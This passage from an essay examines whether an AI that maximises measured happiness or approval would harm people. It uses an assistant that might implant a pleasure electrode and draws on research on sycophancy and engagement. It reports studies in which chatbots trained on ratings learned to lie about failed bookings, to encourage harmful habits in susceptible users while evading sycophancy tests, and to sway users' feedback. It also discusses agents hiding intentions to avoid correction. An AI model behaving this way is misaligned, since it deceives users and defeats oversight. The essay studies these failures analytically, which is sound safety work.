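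That last assumption is doubtful for ordinary pleasure. If Ana's friends give her much of her pleasure, an assistant that neglected them would lower its score. An electrode removes this protection because it can produce pleasure without friends. The theorem is also no objection to a measure that leaves nothing out. A hedonist who thinks friendship matters only for the pleasure it brings would consider an accurate measure of pleasure complete.

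### Wouldn't a clever AI know what we meant?

In 2012 the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that a computer programmed to maximise pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". Given the evidence on "wanting", the drip would more likely make everyone crave things than feel pleasure. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* quotes Marcus while criticising such scenarios. Like Hibbard, many critics find it implausible that a brilliant machine would misunderstand a simple request so badly.

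Bostrom answers that the AI might understand perfectly well that its programmers never wanted electrodes, but its goal would be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Similarly, a couple who use contraception may know exactly why sexual pleasure evolved, but knowing this doesn't make them want a baby. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of AI disasters and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Pinker means that a clever AI need not want to conquer anyone, but his point also supports Bostrom's, because a clever AI need not want what its programmers wanted either.

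Bostrom's answer works if the programmers have already given the AI the wrong goal, but it does not show that they must do so. His programmer had to express happiness as a mathematical function, and in 2014 nobody knew how to do that. Language models have since changed the situation, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A person who asks one for help becoming happier will typically get suggestions about sleep, exercise and friends. Heylighen argues that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge. He concludes that the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, does not apply to them.

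Heylighen is right that a command like "make Ana happy" no longer needs a definition in code. His conclusion is harder to accept, because after language models have learned from text, developers also train them with rewards, which can change what they do. He also argues that no machine could compute a realistic utility function, because the possible outcomes multiply too fast. That may well rule out a perfect maximiser of everything people care about, but Ana's assistant only has to raise a single reading, and the electrode is an obvious way to do that.

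The worry is therefore about the signals used to train an AI rather than the instructions it receives. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes how this could go wrong in a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does. One part of the AI learns how the world works, and another adjusts its desires so that they predict its reward more and more accurately. If people's signs of happiness are part of the reward, the AI's desires will gradually come to fit those signs, even where they don't match real happiness. Even if it understood every instruction Ana gave it, the AI could then want to force people to give good feedback, or to alter them so that they show more happiness, because either would raise its score.

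One remedy the essay discusses is to stop adjusting the AI's desires before they fit the reward too closely. Developers might find the AI's concept of human flourishing, attach a very strong desire to it, and prevent later training from weakening that desire. People do something similar when they refuse to try cigarettes for fear of coming to want them. This remedy assumes that the AI has the right concept when the adjustment stops, and that the concept still gives sensible answers in situations the AI has never met. The essay describes its author's growing pessimism about this approach and offers no neat solution.

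### An assistant that isn't sure what Ana wants

Russell's proposal in *Human Compatible* depends on an AI that is uncertain about what people want and keeps learning about it. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Ana would welcome the electrode, which would be worth 10, and a 10 per cent chance that she would hate it, which would be worth −200. Going ahead has an expected value of

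0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11

If asking her first subtracts 1 from the value, and the assistant goes ahead only when she agrees, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the assistant should ask.

This protects Ana only if the assistant gives enough weight to the possibility that she would object. With these numbers, it would stop asking once it thought the chance that she would hate the electrode was below 0.5 per cent. The assistant must also be unable to influence the evidence about what she wants. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that an AI learning what it should value may shift the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy. For example, Ana's assistant could ask her whether she wants the electrode while a trial one is switched on. B-19 protested when researchers disconnected him, and an assistant that treated such protests as the truth about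 his wishes would have wrongly concluded that he wanted to stay connected.

People could also correct the objective as they go. In the budget example, when Ana has 98 units of stimulation and 1 of friendship, another unit of friendship would add 0.41 to her well-being and another unit of stimulation only 0.05. She could tell the assistant to work on friendship for a while. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated corrections can guarantee improvement, as long as the person keeps choosing the attributes that matter most then. The guarantee also requires that the AI not waste resources, that it change the world slowly enough for the person to react, and that it not interfere with the corrections. If the AI could waste resources freely, switching it off at once would give the best available guarantee. Ana would also have to stay willing to correct the AI. The woman with the thalamic implant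 might not have been, since she soon wanted her stimulator back.

### Forbidding the electrode

If Ana forbade brain surgery, the assistant might turn to drugs, and if she forbade those, to sounds and images designed to hold her attention all day. She couldn't forbid everything that affects her brain, because a conversation with a friend affects it too. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard accepts that an AI's harmful side effects are too numerous and subtle to list and guard against one by one. A list of bans works best when the assistant has few options and its designers know them all.

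A broader rule would let the assistant raise Ana's pleasure only if it left everything else she cares about unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this would work in their model, because if what the objective omits is held fixed, any gain on a suitable objective is a gain for the person. The AI would have to hold steady many things that nobody has fully described, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is hard. If it could, and people also kept updating its objective, the model would eventually reach the best possible state, provided the assumptions behind both remedies held.

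### Asking for less than the maximum

Since most of the harm in the budget example comes near the maximum, a designer might tell the assistant to aim for a good score, such as 200, instead of the highest one. The assistant could reach 200 by putting 50 units into stimulation and 25 into each of the other goods, which would give Ana a well-being of 17.1. But it has no reason to use the whole budget, and the way to reach 200 with the fewest units is to put 66.7 into stimulation and nothing into the other goods. Ana's well-being would then be 8.2, below the 10 she would get from a maximiser.

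Another objection to targets, from Bostrom, is that an AI told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep making more just in case. Its designers could let it stop at 95 per cent confidence, but he points out that it might still reach that level by strange means. *Superintelligence 12* suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil, which would give an AI less reason to make elaborate plans. These limits would probably help while electrodes were expensive, but less so as their price fell.

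Quantilisation, another form of mild optimisation, is meant to keep an AI close to what people ordinarily do. Suppose a thousand plans are typical of what a human assistant might suggest for Ana, and one of them is the electrode. A maximiser would pick the electrode every time. A quantiliser might choose at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, and would pick the electrode 1 per cent of the time. The method assumes that people would rarely suggest terrible plans, and that the assistant doesn't choose too often. If it chose afresh from the same list every day for a year, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of picking the electrode at least once.

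## AI systems already trained on approval and engagement

Developers already train real AI systems on signs that people are pleased. They can reward a chatbot for answers that users mark with a thumbs-up, or rank a social media feed by what attracts the most clicks and comments. These systems provide evidence about premise 1, because they show which measures developers are willing to use, and about premise 3, because training sometimes raises a measure in ways its designers never wanted. Because they can't put an electrode in anyone's brain, they can't test the most extreme part of the argument.

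### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, three days after finishing its release. The problem was sycophancy, meaning that the model flattered users or agreed with them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

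After a language model has learned from text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals assess, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

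A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6, but if its weight drops to 60 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy then. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to expose the fault, since OpenAI judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings that had helped cause it.

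This is OpenAI's own early assessment. The update changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. But OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate their role, and it admitted in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, reproduces that statement. People also noticed the bad result and reversed it within days, a possibility that the argument about Ana tends to leave out.

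### Learning to manipulate simulated users

Companies have good commercial reasons to train on users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect and can make a product more popular. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what might happen if a company trained on ratings without other reward signals to balance them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users.

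In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, who gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. The researchers then trained it on these ratings, and they repeated the rounds until the ratings stopped improving. They did this in four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | The simulated user's situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence | Encourage it |
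| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user to try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then grew worse. In these first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit. This is unrealistic for therapy, because many people with a drug problem would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy experiment with only a minority of users susceptible. Even when that was 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else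 sensible advice.

The sensible majority offered so little protection because a chatbot can get more approval by treating the two groups differently. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about a bad habit. Twenty will give a thumbs-up only if it encourages the habit, and the other 980 only if it gives honest advice. Giving everyone honest advice gets 980 thumbs-ups and encouraging everyone gets 20, but a chatbot that can tell the groups apart can get all 1,000. In the experiment, the chatbot saw background about each user, which implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on it. The result held even when the researchers replaced this hint with other differences between the groups.

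This kind of targeting is also hard to detect. The researchers gave the trained chatbots standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. After therapy training in which 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the scores were no different from before, so the tests did not reveal the targeting.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This improved the chatbots' test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data. Second, they used another language model to remove conversations that looked harmful from the training data. This often helped, but it had the same weakness as Ana's list of bans. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about its bookings and instead started casting doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether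 the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit as best for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this result suggests that an AI's claim to be acting in someone's interests is weak evidence that it is.

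These experiments support premise 3 quite well. Nobody told the chatbots to manipulate anyone. They learned to because it was an easy way to raise their scores. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. But no real people took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected the ratings to reward bad behaviour. They concede that the advice setting was unrealistic, since its users enjoyed the harmful action and then rated the chatbot more highly. The results therefore show what training on ratings can do when some people reward harmful answers, but not how often real users do so.

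### How flattery affects people's judgement

There is good evidence that real people reward at least one kind of bad answer. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models took the user's side. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time.

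The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows how much approval changed the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

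| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The approving replies also did better on measures a company might use. Participants rated their quality 9 to 15 per cent higher and said they were more likely to come back for similar advice. Knowing that a reply came from an AI made people trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read an approving one.

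The effects in the live chat were much smaller than in the imagined disputes, and the chat's design is another reason for caution. In the preprint, under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. No forum had judged these real disputes, and some participants may well have been in the right. Part of the difference could therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people too hard on themselves. A neutral chatbot would have helped to settle this, but Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

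The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, so they do not show whether anyone later lost a friend or regretted the advice. But they establish that people can give higher ratings to advice that makes them less likely to admit a fault. An AI trained on those ratings would learn to give more of that advice.

Some people know that a chatbot is flattering them and value it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyses how users discuss ChatGPT's sycophancy. About 9 per cent of the discussions raised serious concerns, such as that constant validation could encourage people to cut off relationships. Other users compared the chatbot's warmth to established psychotherapy methods, or used it as easily accessible therapy. Somebody who hears only criticism at home might benefit from a little undeserved praise,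 but a thumbs-up doesn't show whether it came from that person or from someone who needs to apologise.

### Engagement and what people say they want

Social media companies face a similar problem with recommender systems, the programs that decide which posts to show people. Engagement (clicks, comments and similar behaviour) is closer to a measure of "wanting" than of pleasure, and people may engage most with posts they would rather not see.

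*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compares rankings of the same pool of posts for young adults who use social media. One ranking maximised engagement, others followed the participants' stated preferences, and others were random. The researchers measured how much the rankings agreed, giving more weight to the top of each list. The rankings based on stated preferences agreed with the engagement ranking even less than the random rankings did.

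If engagement had been unrelated to what people said they wanted, their feeds should have matched the engagement ranking about as well as random feeds did. Their lower score suggests that the ranking tended to put posts near the top that people would have put further down. The engagement feed also gave less priority to trustworthy sources. The participants' feeds exposed them to about as many opposing political views as the engagement feed did, although critics of personal control over feeds sometimes worry that people would shut such views out.

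However, people may describe preferences they wish they had and then find the resulting feed dull, so it matters whether they prefer that feed once they see it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one built from their stated preferences. When an interview was used to elicit those preferences, participants chose the new feed 48 per cent of the time and the baseline 29 per cent, and had no preference 23 per cent of the time. When participants set out their preferences manually in a structured format, 33 per cent preferred the new feed and 28 per cent the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant.

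These results suggest a real but moderate gap. Asking people carefully what they want can produce a feed that more of them prefer, but a large minority still liked the baseline better, and a less effective way of asking removed most of the advantage. Comparing feeds also doesn't measure how much time people spend on social media that they would rather spend elsewhere. Everyone could prefer another feed and still waste little time on the engagement feed, or they could find its posts only slightly worse and lose hours of sleep to it.

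### Reliance on AI and attachment to it

A chatbot that people turn to for comfort or company could become a bigger part of their lives than a news feed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Examples of such distortion include the chatbot confirming a user's delusion or writing every word of their messages to a partner. Claude is made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain both worked at the time.

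Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in those about technical subjects. The researchers add that ChatGPT alone has over 800 million weekly users, so a rare problem could still affect many people.

Sharma and colleagues examined 4,150 conversations in which users showed moderate or severe signs of attachment to a chatbot. Users most often treated it as a substitute therapist or a romantic partner, and some named it and celebrated anniversaries with it. In a separate set of conversations showing heavy reliance, some people asked the chatbot whether to shower or eat first. Most people in this set had some human support, but about a quarter seemed to have no working support.

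Lonely people have more reason to befriend a chatbot, so a record of conversations isn't enough to tell whether the chatbot isolated these people or they were already lonely. For some users, the chatbot may have been the only thing that helped them through a bad year.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gets around this problem by randomly assigning 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Its title states its main conclusion. Those with an AI were asked to have 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters on which they wanted advice, and about 84 per cent completed all 12. The neutral and no-AI groups make this a better design than that of Cheng and colleagues for measuring the effect of flattery itself. But the schedule fixed how often people talked to the AI, so the study is better evidence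 about the effects of regular use than about whether people would let a flattering AI take over their social lives.

Warmth can also be useful. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week trial of chatbots that coached people to be more active. The empathetic version tended to raise people's step counts and their intention to follow its advice more. This is weak evidence, because 18 participants did not finish and empathy did not consistently change how people rated the chatbot. Still, a coach that people like may help them walk more, which benefits them outside the conversation.

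Sharma and colleagues' most relevant finding for Ana's case is that users gave a higher share of thumbs-ups than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Elsewhere in the data, they found about 50 cases in which people had sent messages that the AI wrote or coached, often to a partner or relative. Many of these people regretted it at once, with complaints such as "it wasn't me". This suggests that approval during a conversation can differ from what the same person thinks soon afterwards. But later regret is also an unreliable check. In another 50 or so cases, people had come to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that the AI had supported, and most of them expressed no regret because they still believed them.

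Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will favour and supplies a reward signal for training. Its developers had trained it to give high scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave the higher score to the answer with more potential for distortion. That is not always a mistake, because people may have good reasons to hand over a decision.

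Together with the experiments on flattery and feeds, this is fairly strong evidence that what developers measure can differ from what users endorse on reflection. It doesn't come close to showing that AI has captured people the way stimulation captured the woman with the thalamic implant. Most conversations with Claude showed no severe problem. Capture of that kind remains a prediction about much more capable systems with much more direct means of influencing people.

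### Rewarding an AI with measurements of people

The systems described so far learn mainly from text or from records of what people click. David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose hopes for "grounded signals" were discussed under premise 1, expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience of acting in the world. Their 2025 proposal, quoted at length in AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, lists profit, exam results, hunger, "likes" and pleasure or pain among the signals that could serve as rewards.

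Silver and Sutton do not suggest maximising any one of these. They want a neural network to choose and combine signals to suit what the user has asked for. If Ana asked to get fitter, her reward function might be

reward = a × sleep + b × steps + c × heart health

where a, b and c are weights. She would also tell the agent how satisfied she was, and her feedback would adjust the weights. If she complained of exhaustion, for example, b might fall and a might rise. The agent would then have two levels of goals, with her satisfaction at the top and the measurements below it. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver considers the old example of an AI that covers the world in paperclips. He suggests that an AI with human well-being as its overall goal would notice people's distress and change course, though he says that he doesn't claim to have the answers.

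This safeguard addresses one worry about Ana's assistant, which had a single fixed measure and no reason to revise it. Byrnes replies that the main problem remains. At the lower level, a powerful agent could force Ana to exercise, drug her to make her sleep longer, or strap her step counter to a paint-shaking machine. Changing the weights would only change which of these tricks earned the most reward. He calls the possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit", where every option is bad, so a sophisticated method of choosing doesn't help. At the top level, the agent could threaten or alter Ana to improve her feedback, which is the same danger as with an AI trained on signs of happiness.

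Evidence from chatbots supports part of this reply. Silver and Sutton's safeguard relies on users' satisfaction to correct errors, but Cheng and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the flattering advice. Users in OpenAI's trial also seemed to prefer the model that the company soon had to withdraw. In both cases, feedback would have adjusted the reward in the wrong direction. Williams and colleagues' chatbots went further by changing users' behavior to get better ratings, although the users were simulated.

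But none of these systems threatened anybody, and Byrnes does not expect today's chatbots to do so. He thinks their apparent kindness is mostly real, because language models pick up their habits from human writing. His prediction is about agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. Developers currently train an AI, see what it does, and fix the reward if something goes wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Byrnes accepts that this will keep working for a while, but he expects it to fail once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding its intentions, as Bostrom feared. OpenAI's account of the withdrawal contains no sign of such planning.

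A designer might try to prevent cheats like the paint shaker by having a language model judge whether Ana was really getting fitter. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that such failures will return because the reward functions of future agents will be written in code, not ordinary language. This argument seems incomplete, since the code can call a language model. But he also argues that putting a learning system inside the reward function would only change how the agent cheats. Williams and colleagues' attempt to filter out harmful conversations gives this some support. The judge stopped the chatbot's obvious lies about bookings but missed its subtler attempts to discourage people.

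A short time horizon, such as a goal of improving Ana's fitness over the next hour, might make the agent safer. But Byrnes points out that it would stop the agent from making good long-term plans, which it needs because getting fit takes months. He thinks a reward function that avoids these problems probably exists, but that nobody yet has a plan for one with strong reason to trust it.

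## Whether a life high in reward would be a good life

Suppose Ana's assistant has implanted the electrode, the current gives her real and lasting pleasure, and she wants it to stay on. She has stopped seeing her friends and doesn't miss them. According to premise 4, this life is bad for her. Ana would disagree, so anyone who accepts the premise needs an account of well-being on which she can be wrong about whether her life is good for her.

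### Three theories of well-being

Hedonists, who count only pleasure and pain, can agree that friendship and health are good for people, but only because they bring pleasure or prevent pain. If the electrode gives Ana more pleasure over her lifetime than her old life would have, a hedonist has to conclude that it was good for her.

On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Whether Ana's life is going well then depends on which of her desires count. She is doing very well by her present desires, since she wants the current and has it, but badly by the ones she had before the operation, when she wanted friends, interesting work and no electrode. Most desire theorists also require that the desire actually be fulfilled. If Ana wants her sister to recover from an illness, a false report of recovery does not satisfy that desire. The Internet Encyclopedia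 of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a variant on which believing that one has got what one wants is enough, and if that variant is right, Ana's assistant could improve her life by lying to her.

Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Butlin uses a list that includes pleasure, happiness, aesthetic experience, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement, the development of abilities, and excellence in work and play. Ana has a lot of pleasure but little else on this list, so her life looks poor.

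A list of goods can settle Ana's case only if its goods are weighted against each other. If pleasure keeps adding to well-being at the same rate however much of it she has, enough current could make up for everything she has lost, and the list theorist would agree with the hedonist. To avoid this, the theorist must claim either that more pleasure eventually adds very little or that nothing can replace certain goods. Both claims are plausible, but a hedonist will ask what justifies them when Ana reports no loss.

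### Nozick's experience machine

For decades, most philosophers thought that a single thought experiment had refuted hedonism. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A person floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to their brain, would feel as though they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick later specified that the person would plug in for life and forget having done so. Friendly aliens would run the machines, and everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would have to stay behind to help others.

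Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, even though it offers more pleasure than their own lives. If they do refuse, something other than pleasure seems to matter to them, such as contact with reality. That doesn't prove that contact with reality is good for them, since people can value things that do them no good. Defenders of the argument usually claim only that the value of reality best explains why so many people refuse.

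Ana's electrode is worse than the machine in one way, because it gives her pleasure without even the experience of having friends or writing a novel. It is better in another, because she is not deceived about where she is or where the pleasure comes from.

### What people choose, and why

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 84 per cent preferred reality. Many gave reasons that had little to do with the question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, which is a good reason to stay but doesn't show whether the machine would be good for them. In a study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose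 reality misread the story in a similar way, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople.

People may also refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students were given a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other. Only about 10 per cent swapped, although roughly half should have received the item they liked less. Entering the machine would mean giving up everything they know, so the same bias could affect people's answers.

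The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He told participants they had been living in a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to leave. Weijers then designed a case about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither is the status quo. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences happened in the machine. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that both lives would be equally enjoyable.

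| Case | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original offer (Weijers) | 79 | 16% |
| Already in a machine; the real life is in a maximum-security prison (De Brigard) | 24 | 87% |
| Already in a machine; the real life is that of a millionaire in Monaco (De Brigard) | A small group | 50% |
| Boris, with far more enjoyment in the machine (Weijers) | 82 | 54.5% |
| Boris, with equal enjoyment in both lives (Rowland) | 81 | 10% |

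The prison case is weak evidence of bias, because wanting to stay out of prison is rational. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13 per cent chose reality when they imagined already being in a machine, but it does not mention that their real life would be in prison, which makes the effect look much bigger than it was. The Monaco case is more informative. If contact with reality mattered a great deal to people, more than half of them should have chosen it when it came with a fortune.

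Even there, bias is not the only explanation. *Experience machine experiments* reports Basil Smith's suggestion that people want to keep their existing relationships. Somebody who leaves the machine for Monaco loses everyone they have known, or thought they knew, so refusing may be quite reasonable.

An earlier version of the Boris study gives a rough estimate of the effect of the status quo. In it, 75 of 124 students thought Boris should choose the machine when he had already spent half his life in one, compared with 45 of 93 when he had not. That is a difference of about 12 percentage points, whereas the share choosing the machine rose by nearly 40 points between Nozick's original offer and the later Boris case. The comparison is loose because the groups of students were different and the wording had changed slightly. Still, it suggests that status quo bias explains part of the usual answer,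 and that other changes, such as choosing for a stranger and removing distractions from the story, matter more.

Rowland also points out that a person can value reality and still choose the machine for Boris, if they think a large gain in pleasure is worth more. His own experiment removed that gain, and 73 of 81 people then chose the real life. Critics object that he offered no option for "equally good". A person who thought hedonism was probably true, but wasn't certain, would also choose reality, because they would give up no pleasure by doing so. But Rowland had asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 said the choice made no difference, and most wrote that reality matters in itself.

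De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends the explanation from bias, and adds that people find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But users of Second Life meet other real people there. Their fulfilment may show that friendship does not require physical presence, but it does not show that friendship is possible without another real person.

Together, the studies suggest that most people think reality matters to well-being, and that about half would give it up for somebody else's sake if the gain in pleasure were large enough. Ana's assistant could offer a very large gain. Two other studies come closer to her situation. When Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasure without changing how a person perceives the world, acceptance rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Kimberly Inglis asked participants in China about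 a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant high, like that of heroin, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that we should want to bring about. However, the question was partly a moral one about everybody, and some participants may have found this future boring or disgusting without accepting that the beings in it would be blissful.

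Surveys can't prove premise 4, because a majority can be wrong about what is good for people. But an AI that gave everyone electrodes would stake everyone's whole life on a theory of well-being that most people reject. That is a strong practical reason not to build one, even for someone who thinks hedonism is more likely to be true than any other theory.

### Butlin's test for a target

Butlin avoids choosing between the theories. He proposes that a set of a person's values is a good target for alignment only if a life that scored highly on a measure derived from those values would be good for that person. He uses the objective list as a rough check on which goods a high-scoring life might lack. He also recommends being wary of any target on which a life of simulated experience or direct brain stimulation would score highly, since many philosophers think such a life would not be good.

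The criterion asks about lives with high scores, not typical ones, which suits a target for a capable optimiser.

At first sight, a human life high in reward seems quite good. Butlin supposes that people can get high levels of social reward only from real friendships and family relationships. If so, such a life would contain plenty of food, good relationships and little physical suffering, and it would presumably be happy. The goods most likely to be missing are knowledge, achievement and the exercise of skill.

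The argument depends heavily on the supposition about friendship, which may be false. A brain cannot detect friendship directly, so it relies on faces, voices, touch and attention, and on what the person believes about the people around them. *Reward Function Design*, an online introduction, argues that the innate drives behind human social life depend on a person's thoughts as well as on outward events. If Ana finds it rewarding to think that someone admires her, a convincing imitation of an admirer could have the same effect. Some people already treat a chatbot as a romantic partner. An imitation friend cannot drive her to hospital, and she might eventually discover that it is an imitation. A weak assistant therefore has a reason to prefer real friends, but a stronger one could probably keep up the pretence.

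### Rewards for learning

Butlin answers the worry about knowledge and skill by appealing to intrinsic motivation. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan argue that people have this motivation to learn, explore, play and pursue goals for the sake of the activities themselves. Jürgen Schmidhuber, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer with his colleagues, explain part of this by proposing that progress in learning is itself rewarding.

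A learner makes progress when its predictions improve. These are predictions of what will happen next, such as the next word in a sentence or the path of a ball, and not only of how much reward is coming. If E is the average size of the learner's recent errors in some activity, a simple version of the reward is

reward = E(earlier) − E(now)

Here are some invented errors for three things that Ana might do over four weeks.

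| Activity | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening to a song she knows by heart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Listening to radio static | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Learning Italian | 50 | 40 | 32 | 26 | 24 |

A learner that found surprise itself rewarding would listen to static forever, because nobody can predict it. A reward for progress avoids this problem and also explains why people lose interest in games they have mastered. Someone rewarded for progress would tend to look for activities that are difficult but not hopeless, and move on to harder ones as they improved.

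If people do have a reward of this kind, a high-reward life would include a lot of learning. Butlin suggests that other rewards may explain the rest of intrinsic motivation, in which case the life would also include achievement and excellence. This is an advantage over a target such as the satisfaction of hunger and thirst. A reward of this kind also fits the simulations by Singh and colleagues, in which the most successful learners were rewarded for novelty as well as food.

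But a reward for progress does not distinguish between kinds of knowledge. Suppose that an hour with a new puzzle game reduces Ana's errors from 50 to 10, while an hour of cello practice reduces them by a tenth of a point. An assistant maximising her progress would give her a new puzzle game every hour and never a cello. She would keep learning but never master anything that takes years. The assistant might also consider making her forget each game so that she could learn it again. Under the simple formula it would gain nothing by this, because forgetting would subtract the same 40 points that relearning added. But it would gain if her brain rewarded improvement without penalising forgetting. Like any other reward, this one also depends on a signal in the brain, which an electrode might produce without any learning.

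### Signals that come from inside the head

That possibility is the first of Butlin's three grounds for pessimism. In standard reinforcement learning, reward reaches the learner from outside, like the score in a video game. An animal receives no such score, so its brain has to infer from sights, tastes and other sensations how rewarding an event is, and then generate the signal itself. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, therefore argues that the learner in the theory corresponds to something inside a person's mind, not to the whole person. For this inner learner, the rest of the brain is part of the environment, and a signal from an electrode is as rewarding as one from a meal.

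A designer could try to avoid this by scoring events instead of signals. Dinner with friends might score 5 because of the food and the company, while the electrode scores 0 because electric current is not among the things people innately find rewarding. This would remove the assistant's reason to operate on Ana's brain.

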